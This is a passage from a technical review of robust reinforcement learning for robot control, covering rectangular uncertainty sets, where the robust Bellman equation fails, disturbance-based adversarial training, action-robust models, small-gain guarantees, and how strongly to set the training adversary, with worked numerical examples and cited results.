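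γ/(1 − γ²) × [xp + (1 − x)(1 − p)].

The best choice without memory, *x* = ½, guarantees half of γ/(1 − γ²). For an agent with memory, the random choice in the first round is worth γ/2 = 0.45 on average, and the later rounds add γ³/(1 − γ²), or about 3.84. An agent that knew *p* from the start would get 4.74, so by not knowing *p*, an agent with memory loses only half of the first reward on average.

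Only one state has uncertain dynamics, so no uncertainty is shared across states. Memory helps here because the uncertainty set isn't convex. If *p* could also be ½, an adversary could choose that value, and memory would no longer raise the guarantee because the agent would have nothing useful to learn.

When states share a parameter, learning can help even if the uncertainty set is convex. Grand-Clément gives an example with two rooms, in which the agent will be in room 1 at the next step with probability *p*, regardless of its current room or action. The probability *p* is fixed and can be anything from 0 to 1. At each step the agent bets on whether it will stay in its current room or move. The reward is 0 for a correct bet on staying, 1 for a correct bet on moving, and −1 for a wrong bet.

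Without memory, the agent does best by betting on staying with probability 2/3. It then loses 1/3 per step on average for every *p*, for a discounted total of −3.33 when γ = 0.9. The game against an after-state adversary has the same value. An agent with memory can bet this way for two steps, check which room it was in after the first step, and from then on always bet that it will be in that room next. A single observation is weak evidence about *p*, but it raises the guarantee to about −2.66.

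If the adversary in a disturbance game can change the dynamics at every step, the agent has no reason to learn like this. Even if training succeeds completely, the policy may therefore perform far below what is achievable on a fixed floor.

### Why not solve the original problem directly?

A shared parameter makes the states depend on each other, even in a task with a single step. The robust Bellman equation works one state at a time, and a cleverer version that still did so would not capture this dependence.

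Suppose the agent starts in state X or state Y with equal probability, acts once and stops. In X its best action earns 1 − *p* on average. In Y it can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble worth 2*p* − 1 on average. The same unknown *p*, between 0 and 1, applies in both states. The Bellman equation uses *p* = 1 in X and *p* = 0 in Y, so it gives both states a value of 0 and recommends refusing the gamble. But if the agent accepts the gamble half the time, its expected return is

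½(1 − p) + ½ × ½(2p − 1) = ¼,

whatever *p* is. The gamble in Y acts as insurance, because it pays off for exactly those values of *p* that make X worthless. If the agent always started in Y, it should refuse the gamble, because there would be nothing to insure. The best policy in Y thus depends on how likely the agent was to start in X.

The example comes from Grand-Clément, whose theorem on the failure of the Bellman equation outside the s-rectangular case also covers compact sets that are not convex. For such a set 𝒫, the theorem concerns the convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages of the kernels in 𝒫. The Bellman equation gives the best worst-case return over the hull for all rewards, discount factors and distributions of starting states if and only if the hull is s-rectangular. The hull is s-rectangular exactly when, for every assignment of numbers to transitions, a single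 kernel in 𝒫 minimises the expected number in every state at once. A shared coefficient typically violates this condition, because for the same assignment, high friction can give the minimum in one state and low friction in another.

The theorem requires the equation to work for all rewards, so the equation may still work for a particular task. But no wider class of convex sets is safe to use without checking the rewards.

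Giving up on the Bellman equation brings a second difficulty. For general convex sets, merely finding the worst-case return of a given policy is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases unless P = NP. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from earlier work, uses a traveller on a map of *n* towns:

1. The agent has no decisions to make. The adversary chooses the probabilities with which the traveller takes each road out of each town.
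2. For every town, the probabilities on the roads leading into it must also add up to 1. This constraint ties the rows of different states together.
3. The traveller starts at home and earns 1 at each visit there, so the adversary tries to delay every return.
4. Because of the constraint, the average time between visits home is at most *n* steps. The return is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it equals this number only if the traveller always comes home after exactly *n* steps.
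5. The adversary can achieve this only if the map has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Computing the worst-case return would therefore reveal whether such a trip exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

The rectangular hull drops the constraint on arrivals, and the problem becomes easy.

The problem is easier when the only uncertainty is a single friction coefficient, because one can evaluate a policy at many values of the coefficient and take the lowest return. Finding the best policy is still hard in general. Grand-Clément notes that even with only two fixed kernels, maximising the lower of the two returns is NP-hard when the agent may use memory.

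### Partial remedies

The most direct remedy is to have the adversary in the training game pick one coefficient at the start of each run and keep it. Against a fixed policy, the adversary's best choice is then the worst coefficient in the set for that policy, as in the robust MDP. However, the agent now needs memory and faces the hard optimisation problem just described. Other remedies keep the computation manageable by restricting the uncertainty set or the adversary.

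**Factor models.** Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, build every row of the kernel from a small number *r* of shared distributions over next states, called factors:

P(·|s, a) = Σᵢ u_sa(i) wᵢ.

The known weights u_sa(i) are nonnegative and sum to 1 for each state-action pair. The adversary chooses each factor wᵢ from its own set, independently of the other factors, which makes the overall uncertainty set r-rectangular. For example, if two states have identical rows that depend on one unknown factor *w*, the adversary must use the same *w* in both, whereas the rectangular hull would allow a different *w* in each.

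Goyal and Grand-Clement assume that rewards depend only on the current state and action. They prove that some optimal policy then needs neither memory nor randomisation, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding it. In their experiments, this policy had a better worst-case return than a policy computed for an s-rectangular set, and it also did better under the estimated kernel. They conclude that factor models are less conservative.

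Grand-Clément's later notes show that, under the same assumption about rewards, every memoryless policy has the same worst-case return over an r-rectangular set as over its sa-rectangular hull. Given the values of the next states, the adversary makes each factor put as much probability as possible on low-value ones. This choice is the worst in every row that uses the factor, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing differently in different states. The gain in the experiments must therefore come from comparing the factor model with an s-rectangular set that is not its hull.

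A factor model of this kind therefore cannot represent the hill, where the hull changes the answer. If rewards may depend on the next state, even one factor can represent such conflicts, as in the two-room example, but evaluating a policy is then NP-hard again.

Mannor and colleagues proposed k-rectangular sets in 2016 for tasks with a fixed number of steps, in which the agent visits each state at most once. The adversary's past choices restrict its later ones. A set is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, these restrictions can leave at most *k* different sets of choices. The agent can then add a label for the current set of choices to the state and solve an sa-rectangular problem with at most *k* times as many states.

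In one such model, called "lightning does not strike twice", the adversary may depart from an estimated kernel at most *K* times. The label counts the departures so far, so *k* = *K* + 1. A friction coefficient with *m* possible values also fits, with *k* at most *m* + 1, because once a choice reveals the coefficient, all later choices are fixed. On the hill, an adversary that picks *p* for the climb must keep it for the slide. The risky route is again worth 1, and the robot picks the correct route.

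However, the agent must see the probabilities that the adversary chose. A real robot sees only that it slipped, which could happen on almost any floor. Grand-Clément calls this an important limitation. Grand-Clément also notes that *k* can be very large for some sets and that it is unclear how to extend the method to tasks without a fixed end.

*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine et al., 2024) lets the adversary change the environment's parameters during a run, but only by a limited amount at each step. Temporally coupled attacks limit a disturbance in a similar way. If *p* can change by at most *L* between the climb and the slide, the risky route is worth at least 1 − *L*. The robot should go over the top if *L* is below 0.4 and take the safe route if it is above. Setting *L* = 0 gives the problem with fixed friction, and *L* = 1 gives the step-by-step game. The designer has to know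 roughly how fast the real parameter can change, but for friction, temperature or wear this may be easier to estimate than a probability distribution.

*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) examines which combinations of agent and adversary the Bellman equation works for. Each player may use the full history, the current state and time, or the current state alone. Combining these options with different assumptions about the uncertainty set and whether the agent may randomise gives 36 cases, all with s- or sa-rectangular sets.

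The equation gives the right value whenever the adversary can use at least as much information as the agent. It is also right whenever the set is sa-rectangular, and whenever the set is s-rectangular and convex and the agent randomises. In the five cases where it fails, the agent can use more information than the adversary. Wang and colleagues relate these failures to the agent's ability to learn about the adversary during play.

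For an agent with memory and an adversary that keeps to one kernel, one proposed policy explores, estimates the kernel and then exploits it. Its performance approaches the optimum as γ approaches 1, because a longer horizon gives the agent more time to use what it has learned. This handles uncertainty that is fixed over time, but the adversary can still choose its kernel separately in each state.

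### When the hull is the right choice

All of these remedies rely on the real dynamics being more constrained than the hull, which is not always the case. A building may have carpet in one room and wet tiles in the next, so that friction depends on the state. The dynamics can also change during a walk as motors warm up, batteries run down and loads shift. Wang and colleagues give hidden variables as another reason to allow an adversary with memory. If the real system depends on something that neither the agent nor the simulator can observe, its dynamics will appear to the agent to depend on the past, even if the underlying laws never change.

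A policy that relies on a fixed kernel can fail badly if the kernel changes. The agent that learns *p* in the first round and then always picks the same action is guaranteed an expected return of 4.29 if *p* stays fixed. If *p* switches once, right after the first round, the agent picks the wrong action from then on and its expected return drops to 0.45. The policy that picks at random in every round still gets 2.37.

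The robot on the hill faces the same trade-off. It loses 0.4 by taking the safe route if the friction is the same on both sides. It can lose 0.6 by going over the top if the near side is icy and the far side is dry.

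## Can the adversary reproduce the model errors that matter?

In the hill example, the adversary could set the friction directly. In most disturbance games it can only push the robot or interfere with its motors, and the designer hopes these disturbances will reproduce the effects of the simulator's errors. An equilibrium protects the agent only from dynamics that the adversary's allowed actions can produce, so the designer needs to know which dynamics those are.

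### The set behind the game

As in RARL, the game's uncertainty set contains every kernel P_ν that the simulator produces with an allowed adversary policy ν. If both players move at once, the real kernel belongs to this set only if, in every state, a single distribution of pushes reproduces the real transition probabilities for all of the agent's actions. This is a strict condition. Suppose the simulator computes x′ = x + u + w, where *u* is the agent's action and *w* the adversary's push, but the real motor delivers only 80% of the commanded force. The adversary would have to push by −0.2u to reproduce this error. That push depends on *u*, so no single distribution works for every action, and the real kernel lies outside the set.

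A weaker condition is enough to guarantee a single deterministic policy's performance. If the agent always takes the action π(x) in state *x*, the adversary can predict it and push with −0.2π(x), which depends only on the state. As long as this push stays within the limit in every state the real robot visits, the policy's real return is at least its worst-case return in the game. This guarantee does not extend to a policy that randomises, because the adversary must choose its push before it knows the agent's action.

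### A force in place of a wrong coefficient

Now suppose the motor works perfectly but the simulator has a wrong coefficient, and the real system is x′ = 1.2x + u. The simulator matches it if the adversary's push is w = 0.2x. An adversary with a force limit of 0.5 can produce this push only where |x| is at most 2.5. Near x = 0 the real error is almost zero, but the adversary can still push with the full 0.5.

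Both mismatches affect the solution. Let the agent's action range from −1 to 1, and let each step cost x², with γ = 0.9.

Far from zero, the game gives too little protection. At x = 6 in the game, the agent pushes back with −1 and the adversary can add only 0.5, so the state falls to 5.5 and keeps falling. The agent can recover this way from any state. In the real system, the state grows from 6 to 6.2 and then 6.44 even though the agent pushes back as hard as it can. The same runaway growth occurs from every state beyond 5, but the agent can't learn this from the game.

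Near zero, the game makes the agent too cautious. The real system stays at x = 0 for free if the agent does nothing. In the game, the adversary can put the state at least 0.5 away from zero at every step, whatever the agent does, so the best achievable cost from x = 0 is

0.25 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 2.25.

If the agent could switch the machine off at x = 0 for a single payment of 1, the equilibrium policy would do so to protect against a disturbance that a wrong coefficient can never cause.

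Raising the limit lets the adversary reproduce larger errors, but it also lets the adversary push too hard where the error is small. A limit of 1 covers the error up to |x| = 5, but the adversary can then cancel the agent's strongest push anywhere. In the game, an agent at x = 3 never gets closer to zero, while the real system can go from 3 to about 0.02 in five steps. No constant limit fits an error that grows with |x|. An adversary that instead sets the coefficient, anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, produces exactly the pushes with |w| ≤ 0.2|x|. It can still change the coefficient from step to step, so the problem of the rectangular hull remains.

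### Where the adversary can interfere

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) separates adversaries that add an external force from those that set physical parameters such as mass or friction. Lutter, Mannor and colleagues, in *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* (2021), use a finer division into four types. They describe the system by

ẋ = a(x; θ) + B(x; θ)u,

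where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, *a* is the motion without any motor input, the matrix *B* translates motor commands into motion, and θ contains the physical parameters. Each adversary adds a disturbance ξ in a different place:

| Adversary | Disturbed dynamics | Intended to represent | An error it cannot reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | a(x; θ) + B(x; θ)u + ξ | Physics missing from the simulator | Any error larger than the limit on ξ |
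| Action | a(x; θ) + B(x; θ)(u + ξ) | Imperfect motors | Friction in a joint that no motor drives |
| Observation | a(x + ξ; θ) + B(x + ξ; θ)u | Imperfect sensors | Wrong gravity for a body in free fall |
| Parameter | a(x; θ + ξ) + B(x; θ + ξ)u | Wrong masses or lengths | Play in the gears, if the simulator has no parameter for it |

A state adversary alone could imitate all the others if its limit were large enough. Lutter and colleagues reject this option because it ignores the structure of the simulator's errors and makes the policy too conservative.

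Their observation adversary shifts the state from which the simulator computes the motion. Other observation adversaries show the agent a false state while the physics continues from the true one. The false state changes only which action the agent takes, so the possible dynamics depend on the agent's policy. This game has no fixed uncertainty set, so the theorems on robust MDPs do not apply to it directly.

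Lutter and colleagues derive formulas for the worst disturbances from the gradient of the value function, which points towards better states. The state adversary pushes in the opposite direction. The action adversary does the same as far as the motors allow. The parameter adversary sets each parameter to one end of its range and may jump to the other end as the state changes. A simulated pendulum could thus go from 15% too heavy to 15% too light from one moment to the next, although a real pendulum's mass does not change this way.

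They trained one policy against a single adversary that combined all four disturbances, whereas some methods use a population of adversaries. The parameters could vary by 15% in either direction. The task was to swing up and balance a pendulum on two physical machines: a cart on a track and a Furuta pendulum, which hangs from a rotating arm. Small weights attached to the pendulum changed its mass. The robust policy's successful swing-ups looked almost the same with every weight, while those of policies from standard algorithms deteriorated.

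Without extra weights, the robust policy had an average reward of −74 on the cart, compared with −144 for the same algorithm without an adversary. On the Furuta pendulum, the robust policy did worse than the one trained without an adversary, with −278 compared with −82. It had learned to correct small deviations with very strong actions, and slight delays in the control loop turned these corrections into chatter while it balanced. Training made the policy more robust to the errors the four adversaries could produce, but none of them could delay a signal, and the policy became more sensitive to delays.

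Because the four disturbances always acted together, we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped. The appendix to *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* has a more informative comparison, although it uses random variation rather than an adversary. Randomising the simulator's parameters improved the average reward of soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, from −351 to −92 on the Furuta pendulum, but lowered it from −145 to −296 on the cart, with large differences between runs. The Furuta pendulum weighs only 24 grams, so its main model error is wrong parameters. The main errors on the cart are friction and play in its drive, which the randomisation did not vary.

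### Disturbing the agent's own actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two games in which the adversary works through the agent's actions. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the disturbance strength in both. If the agent chooses *a* and the adversary chooses *b*, then:

- In the probabilistic model, the environment executes *b* with probability α and *a* otherwise.
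- In the noisy model, it always executes the blend (1 − α)a + αb.

The probabilistic model is a robust MDP. To see why, let q(s, a) be the reward for action *a* plus the discounted value of the next state. The Bellman equation is

v(s) = (1 − α) max over a of q(s, a) + α min over b of q(s, b).

The two choices do not affect each other, so it makes no difference who moves first, and the agent never needs to randomise. The corresponding uncertainty set consists of the rows

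(1 − α)P(· | s, a) + α Σ_b ν(b | s) P(· | s, b),

for every possible adversary policy ν. Tessler and colleagues show that this set is convex and rectangular, and that the game's optimal policy solves the robust MDP over it. The adversary's action affects the reward in the same way, so the set must contain rewards as well as kernels. Each kernel has to stay paired with the rewards from the same ν, since an opponent that could choose them separately might do more damage.

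Every row in the set keeps at least a share 1 − α of the simulator's probabilities. If α is 0.1 and the simulator is deterministic, a real robot covered by the set must do exactly what the simulator predicts at least 90% of the time. If the simulator has a wrong mass or coefficient, the real outcome differs slightly from the prediction at almost every step, so the real robot falls outside the set however small the error is.

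For the noisy model, Tessler and colleagues prove an equivalence with a zero-sum game but give no matching robust MDP. They also show that the agent may have to randomise. Their example has one state, actions from −1 to 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. With α = 0.1, if the agent always plays 1, the adversary plays −1, so the executed action is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. An agent that picks 1 or −1 at random guarantees an average reward of 0.81, because any disturbance that lowers the reward for one choice raises it for the other.

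The noisy game has an equilibrium in policies that may randomise, and the adversary's equilibrium policy determines one fixed transition kernel and its rewards. By the earlier result on best responses, the agent's equilibrium policy is therefore a robust optimum over all the dynamics and rewards that blended actions can produce. This set can include small, persistent errors, but only those the motors could cause. In the scalar system with α = 0.1, the adversary can shift an agent's action of 0 by at most 0.1, so it can reproduce the error 0.2x only when |x| ≤ 0.5.

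Tessler and colleagues expected the probabilistic model to suit sudden pushes and the noisy model to suit a change in mass. But when they tested the one-legged Hopper with masses not used in training, the probabilistic model did better, although this did not hold for every robot. Both models also often beat the ordinary algorithm when nothing had changed. Success with a new mass is therefore weak evidence that the adversary reproduced the mass error, because the training seems to help in other ways too. It may help through exploration, since the probabilistic adversary made the agent try enough different actions that it needed no added noise.

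### When protection against forces covers model errors

Robust control can use gain, the quantity that H-infinity control limits, to cover errors that grow with the state, which a fixed force limit cannot cover. For the scalar system, the gain is the largest possible value of ‖x‖ / ‖w‖ when the system starts at rest, where ‖x‖ is the square root of Σ|xₜ|² over all steps.

The small-gain argument treats the model error as a second system that receives *x* and returns a push. In the scalar example the push is 0.2x, so the error has a gain of 0.2. Suppose the agent uses u = −0.5x. The simulated system is then x′ = 0.5x + w, which has a gain of 2 (a constant push of 1, for instance, settles at x = 2). Connecting the two systems gives the real one:

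1. The starting state contributes some amount *c* to ‖x‖, and the pushes add at most twice their own size, so ‖x‖ ≤ c + 2‖w‖.
2. The model error produces the pushes, so ‖w‖ ≤ 0.2‖x‖.
3. Together these give ‖x‖ ≤ c + 0.4‖x‖, and hence ‖x‖ ≤ c/0.6.

The state therefore cannot grow without bound. George Zames proved in 1966 that, in general, the combined system is stable if both parts are stable on their own and the product of their gains is below 1. For the agent above, this guarantees stability under every error with a gain below 0.5, including errors that change over time or depend on the past. With the weaker controller u = −0.1x, the simulated system has a gain of 10 and the product is 2. The theorem then no longer guarantees stability, and the state of the real system, x′ = 1.1x, grows without bound.

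The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the real coefficient were 0.4, the error would have a gain of 0.6 and the product would be 1.2, which fails the condition. Yet the real system under u = −0.5x would be x′ = −0.1x, which is stable. The theorem also concerns stability, not return, so a policy that satisfies the condition need not be a robust optimum.

The error must enter the system where the disturbance does and depend only on quantities in the measured output; otherwise, the gains refer to the wrong signals. For a weak motor, the error depends on *u*, so the output must include *u* as well as *x*.

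A game with bounded forces can easily fail to establish such a guarantee, because the gain must hold for disturbances of every size and the game includes only those within the limit. A robot's motors also have limits. If the agent's action cannot exceed 1, a constant push of 1.1 drives the scalar system ever further from zero, so its gain is infinite.

Guarantees for nonlinear robots usually hold only in part of the state space. *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (2019) combines model uncertainty, nonlinearity and outside disturbances in one term, and computes a conservative region that the system cannot leave. This region could be small for a walking robot, because its feet strike the ground abruptly and it may be unable to get up after a fall.

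Training an adversary does not supply the missing bound. *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019) trains a disturber to find the input with the greatest gain. Any disturbance it finds gives only a lower bound on the gain, but the small-gain argument requires an upper bound.

*Taming the Adversary* trains the agent and the adversary on the ratio of accumulated cost to accumulated squared force, and states that this gives no formal H-infinity guarantee because the ratio describes only one pair of policies. Although the adversary applies only forces, the resulting controller had the lowest cost of the methods compared in eight of nine combinations of masses on a double pendulum. Its advantage was less clear on a single pendulum.

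### Adversaries built from measured errors

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) points out that robust reinforcement learning methods require the designer to choose an uncertainty set or a prior over the dynamics in advance. Measurements could replace some of this guesswork. An engineer can record transitions of the real robot, feed the same states and actions into the simulator, and calculate the push that would explain each difference between the real and simulated results. In the scalar system this gives 0.2 at x = 1 and 0.6 at x = 3, so the error grows with the state. Lutter and colleagues named learning the adversary's limits from physical data as future work in 2021.

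Several newer methods measure model error and use it to correct the simulator. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2026) explicitly models the remaining difference between simulator and robot, and recalibrates when it detects an anomaly. Its stated reason is that the guarantees of adversarial training hold only for an assumed set of disturbances, and an unexpected fault can fall outside that set. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) describes grounded action transformation, a method by Hanna and Stone that changes the agent's action inside the simulator so that the outcome matches the real one. The size of these changes could serve as a measured limit for an action adversary.

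*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, comes closer to an adversary based on data. It describes using real data to infer simulation parameters and notes that the lowest-return dynamics in an ensemble of models act like adversarial samples. If every model in the ensemble fits the data, such an adversary can choose only errors consistent with the data.

Other methods use richer disturbances without measuring them. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) use neural networks to add torques that depend on the robot's state. These torques can imitate nonlinear motors and yielding contacts, which randomised parameters cannot, and the trained humanoids were more robust in simulation and in reality. *Sim2Act* (2026) learns its simulator from historical data but defines robustness through Gaussian noise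 on the predictions, which need not resemble the simulator's actual errors.

The designer has measurements only for states the robot has visited. To fill the gaps, the adversary in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) changes the agent's policy to find where the simulator is unreliable, and the method then collects more data there. How the designer summarises the data also matters. If the logs of the scalar system extend only to |x| = 2 and the designer keeps just the largest error, 0.4, the limit is again a constant, and it is too low once |x| exceeds 2.

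## How strong should the adversary be?

Even an adversary that disturbs the right part of the system can be too weak or too strong. Designers set its strength in one of two ways, which lead to different robust problems. RARL puts a hard bound on each disturbance, while Morimoto and Doya's game penalizes the adversary for it.

### Bounds and prices

Under a hard bound, every disturbance within the limit is free, and the solution guarantees nothing for kernels outside the resulting uncertainty set.

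Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, study the version with a price. The adversary may pick any kernel P̂, but the agent's total grows by a charge D for the distance between P̂ and the simulator's kernel P:

max over π of min over P̂ of E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ + γD(P̂, P) ) ].

D is the penalty on the adversary for moving the transition kernel away from the nominal one. If D is zero up to some distance and infinite beyond it, the game is the ordinary robust MDP with a hard bound. If D is finite everywhere, the adversary can choose any kernel, and the guarantee weakens gradually as the penalties grow. Under any kernel, a policy with value V in the game has a return of at least V minus the discounted penalties.

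A common charge is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Zhang and colleagues prove that this game is equivalent to a risk-sensitive MDP, whose Bellman equation replaces the expected value of the next state with

−(1/β) log E[ exp(−βV(s′)) ].

This expression gives extra weight to low values. The adversary's best reply multiplies the probability of each next state by exp(−βV(s′)) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose that β = 1 and the simulator gives two next states equal probability. The adversary's reply then depends on how much the two differ in value:

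| Difference in value | Probability of the worse state | KL divergence from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

For these next-state values, each of the adversary's replies is also the worst among those with no greater KL divergence. The same penalty coefficient therefore acts like a radius of 0.11 in one state and 0.60 in another, because the adversary makes a larger change where it can do more harm. A single hard radius would set the same limit on the change in every state.

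A bound on the disturbance works well when an engineer knows the physical limits, such as a payload of at most 2 kg. Zhang and colleagues recommend penalizing the disturbance instead when nobody can state the uncertainty set explicitly. But the effect of a penalty depends on the scale of the rewards, so doubling every reward without changing the penalty makes the adversary stronger. In linear-quadratic games, the adversary can drive the cost to infinity if the penalty is too low.

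### How a radius becomes a penalty

For some uncertainty sets, a formula can replace the adversary. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, show that the worst case over a ball of rewards and kernels equals the ordinary return with a penalty, or regularizer, subtracted at each step. For a fixed policy in state *s*, the penalty comes from three steps:

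1. Let e(a) be the error in the reward for action *a*, and let the size of the whole vector, √(Σₐ e(a)²), be at most α. The error changes the expected reward by Σₐ π(a|s)e(a). The lowest possible value of this sum is −α‖π_s‖, where ‖π_s‖ = √(Σₐ π(a|s)²).
2. Let p(s′, a) be the error in the kernel, with size at most ρ. It changes the discounted value of the next state by γ Σ π(a|s)p(s′, a)v(s′), which is at least −γρ‖v‖‖π_s‖.
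3. The robust Bellman equation for this policy is therefore the ordinary one minus (α + γρ‖v‖)‖π_s‖.

The factor ‖π_s‖ is 1 for a policy that always picks the same action and 1/√n for one that spreads its choices evenly over *n* actions. Uncertain rewards thus lead to a penalty that depends only on the policy and favours randomising, while the penalty from uncertain dynamics also depends on the states' values.

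The second step needs a correction, which Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022) supply in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*. The probabilities in each row must still sum to 1, so the errors in a row must sum to 0. Adding the same number to every state's value then makes no difference to the damage, and the penalty should contain the spread of the values instead of their size:

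κ(v) = √( Σₛ (v(s) − v̄)² ), where v̄ is the mean value.

Suppose there are two states, worth 10 and 8, with γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.1 and a deterministic policy. The original penalty for the kernel error is about 1.15, while the corrected one is about 0.13. A direct calculation confirms the corrected penalty, because the worst error moves about 0.07 of probability from the better state to the worse one, which lowers the value by 0.9 × 0.07 × 2, or about 0.13.

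The corrected formula is exact if the radius is small enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1. For sa-rectangular balls, each state-action pair has its own penalty, α_sa + γρ_sa κ(v), without the factor ‖π_s‖.

The formula saves a lot of computation. On a five-by-five grid, Derman and colleagues took 0.02 seconds to evaluate a policy with the penalty and 54.8 seconds by solving the worst-case problem at each step. However, their convergence proof requires ρ to be below (1 − γ)/(γ√S), where S is the number of states. For γ = 0.99 and 100 states, this is about 0.001. The designer still has to choose the adversary's strength, because the radius sets the weight of the penalty.

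### Too weak and too strong

A made-up example shows what happens when the strength is wrong. A robot can run across a room or walk carefully, and an adversary pushes it once. The table gives the robot's return:

| | No push | Light push | Hard push | Crushing push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run** | 10 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| **Walk carefully** | 8 | 8 | 7 | 0 |

If the bound allows only light pushes, running has the better worst case (9 against 8), so the robot runs, as it would without an adversary. If the bound allows hard pushes, the robot learns to walk carefully (7 against 3). If it allows crushing pushes, both policies have a worst-case return of 0. Every policy then solves the game, so the robot has no incentive to prefer the one that copes with hard pushes.

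Penalties on the adversary can fail in the same ways. Suppose that the adversary's penalty, which is added to the robot's reward, is 1 for a light push, 3 for a hard one and 9 for a crushing one. Running is then worth 6 and walking 8, so the robot walks. If the penalties triple, the adversary never pushes and the robot runs. If they fall to a tenth of their original values, the adversary always chooses the crushing push, and both policies are worth 0.9.

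In longer tasks, the right strength can also vary from state to state. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from a strong disturbance on open ground, but the same disturbance on the bridge may make crossing impossible however long the agent trains.

### Limiting the adversary's effect on stability

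Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, argue that in systems that are hard to stabilise, the adversary learns to destroy stability faster than the agent learns to maintain it. Their remedy is a condition from H-infinity control:

E[F(s′)] − F(s) ≤ ½( c²‖w‖ − ‖r‖ ).

Here *w* is the disturbance, *r* is the reward signal, *c* is the permitted gain, and F is a nonnegative function that acts like stored energy. The condition allows F to grow only by as much as the disturbance supplies. Training subtracts a multiple of any excess from both players' objectives, so the adversary is penalised for disturbances that destabilise the system.

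In the tests, Zhai and colleagues varied the masses of two body parts between 0.1 and 1.9 times their training values, which gave 100 combinations. They counted the combinations in which the robot failed in fewer than 2% of runs:

| Training method | Pendulum | Double pendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 59.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
| RARL | 72.8 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 20.4 |
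| Random masses from the test range | 78.0 | 33.3 | 84.3 | 22.0 |
| Dissipation constraint | 77.1 | 44.1 | 87.3 | 38.4 |

They also raised the adversary's force limit from 1.3 to 5.8. On the two pendulums, RARL's results collapsed once the limit passed a certain point, while the constrained method tolerated stronger adversaries. The limit made little difference on HalfCheetah, a very stable two-legged runner. On Hopper, both methods' results rose and fell irregularly, so more force did not reliably produce a more useful adversary.

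The theory behind the constraint does not guarantee these results. It requires F to be nonnegative, but Zhai and colleagues train F to match the advantage, which can be negative because it measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. In practice the constraint is a penalty that discourages instability, and the designer still has to choose *c*.

### Starting with a clumsy adversary

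In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) keep the force limit fixed and change how well the adversary uses it. Their adversary picks each push with probability proportional to exp(−J/τ), where J is the return the agent would get after that push and τ is the temperature. At a high temperature the pushes are almost random, and as τ approaches 0 the adversary almost always picks the most damaging one. This amounts to penalizing the adversary by τ times the KL divergence between its policy and uniformly random pushing. The curriculum gradually lowers τ to almost 0.

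After each round, the algorithm shifts the distribution from which it draws τ as far towards zero as it can while keeping the agent's expected return above a threshold and limiting how much the distribution changes at once.

Reddi and colleagues tested the agents on 15 simulated control tasks. They measured performance under attack by freezing each trained agent and training a new adversary against it, and robustness by changing conditions such as mass and friction with no adversary present. Compared with soft actor-critic trained without an adversary, the curriculum improved performance by 4.2% and robustness by 48.7%. RARL lowered performance by 5.7% and improved robustness by 10.1%. When they used the same rule to raise the force limit instead of lowering the temperature, performance fell by 14.7% and robustness by 3.3%. Gradually increasing the difficulty therefore doesn't explain the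 whole gain, and it seems to matter that the adversary starts with strong but poorly aimed pushes.

The curriculum ends with a fully rational adversary at the full force limit, so it can bring the adversary to a given strength but doesn't determine what that strength should be. For each task, Reddi and colleagues set the force limit by hand, from 0.0005 to 600, and the return threshold, from 1 to 2,000.

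### Excluding impossible conditions

In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) let the designer set a minimum return, λ, instead of a limit on the adversary's force. A condition is feasible if some policy, trained for that condition alone, can achieve a return of at least λ. If the adversary picks an infeasible condition, the agent receives a large fixed payoff whatever it does, so the adversary learns to avoid such conditions.

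In the pushing example, λ = 5 excludes the crushing push, under which no policy earns more than 0, and the robot learns to walk carefully. But λ = 8 also excludes the hard push, whose best possible return is 7, and the robot goes back to running. The threshold controls the strength of the adversary, and it can be too high or too low.

In one test by Lanier and colleagues, an agent on a small platform surrounded by lava must find a goal that an adversary hides. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. Stepping into lava carries a penalty of 15 and ends the episode. An ordinary adversary always puts the goal in the lava, so the agent learns to jump in at once to avoid wasting steps. With λ = −10, goals in the lava are infeasible, so the agent learns to search the platform.

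Lanier and colleagues also tested three simulated robots, with three thresholds for each. The adversary chose the distribution of horizontal pushes on the torso. Ordinary worst-case training consistently failed because the adversary chose pushes that made the task impossible. Training with the feasibility rule produced agents with a high worst-case return over the feasible conditions. Training with random pushes did about as well in some cases, such as Hopper with λ = 600.

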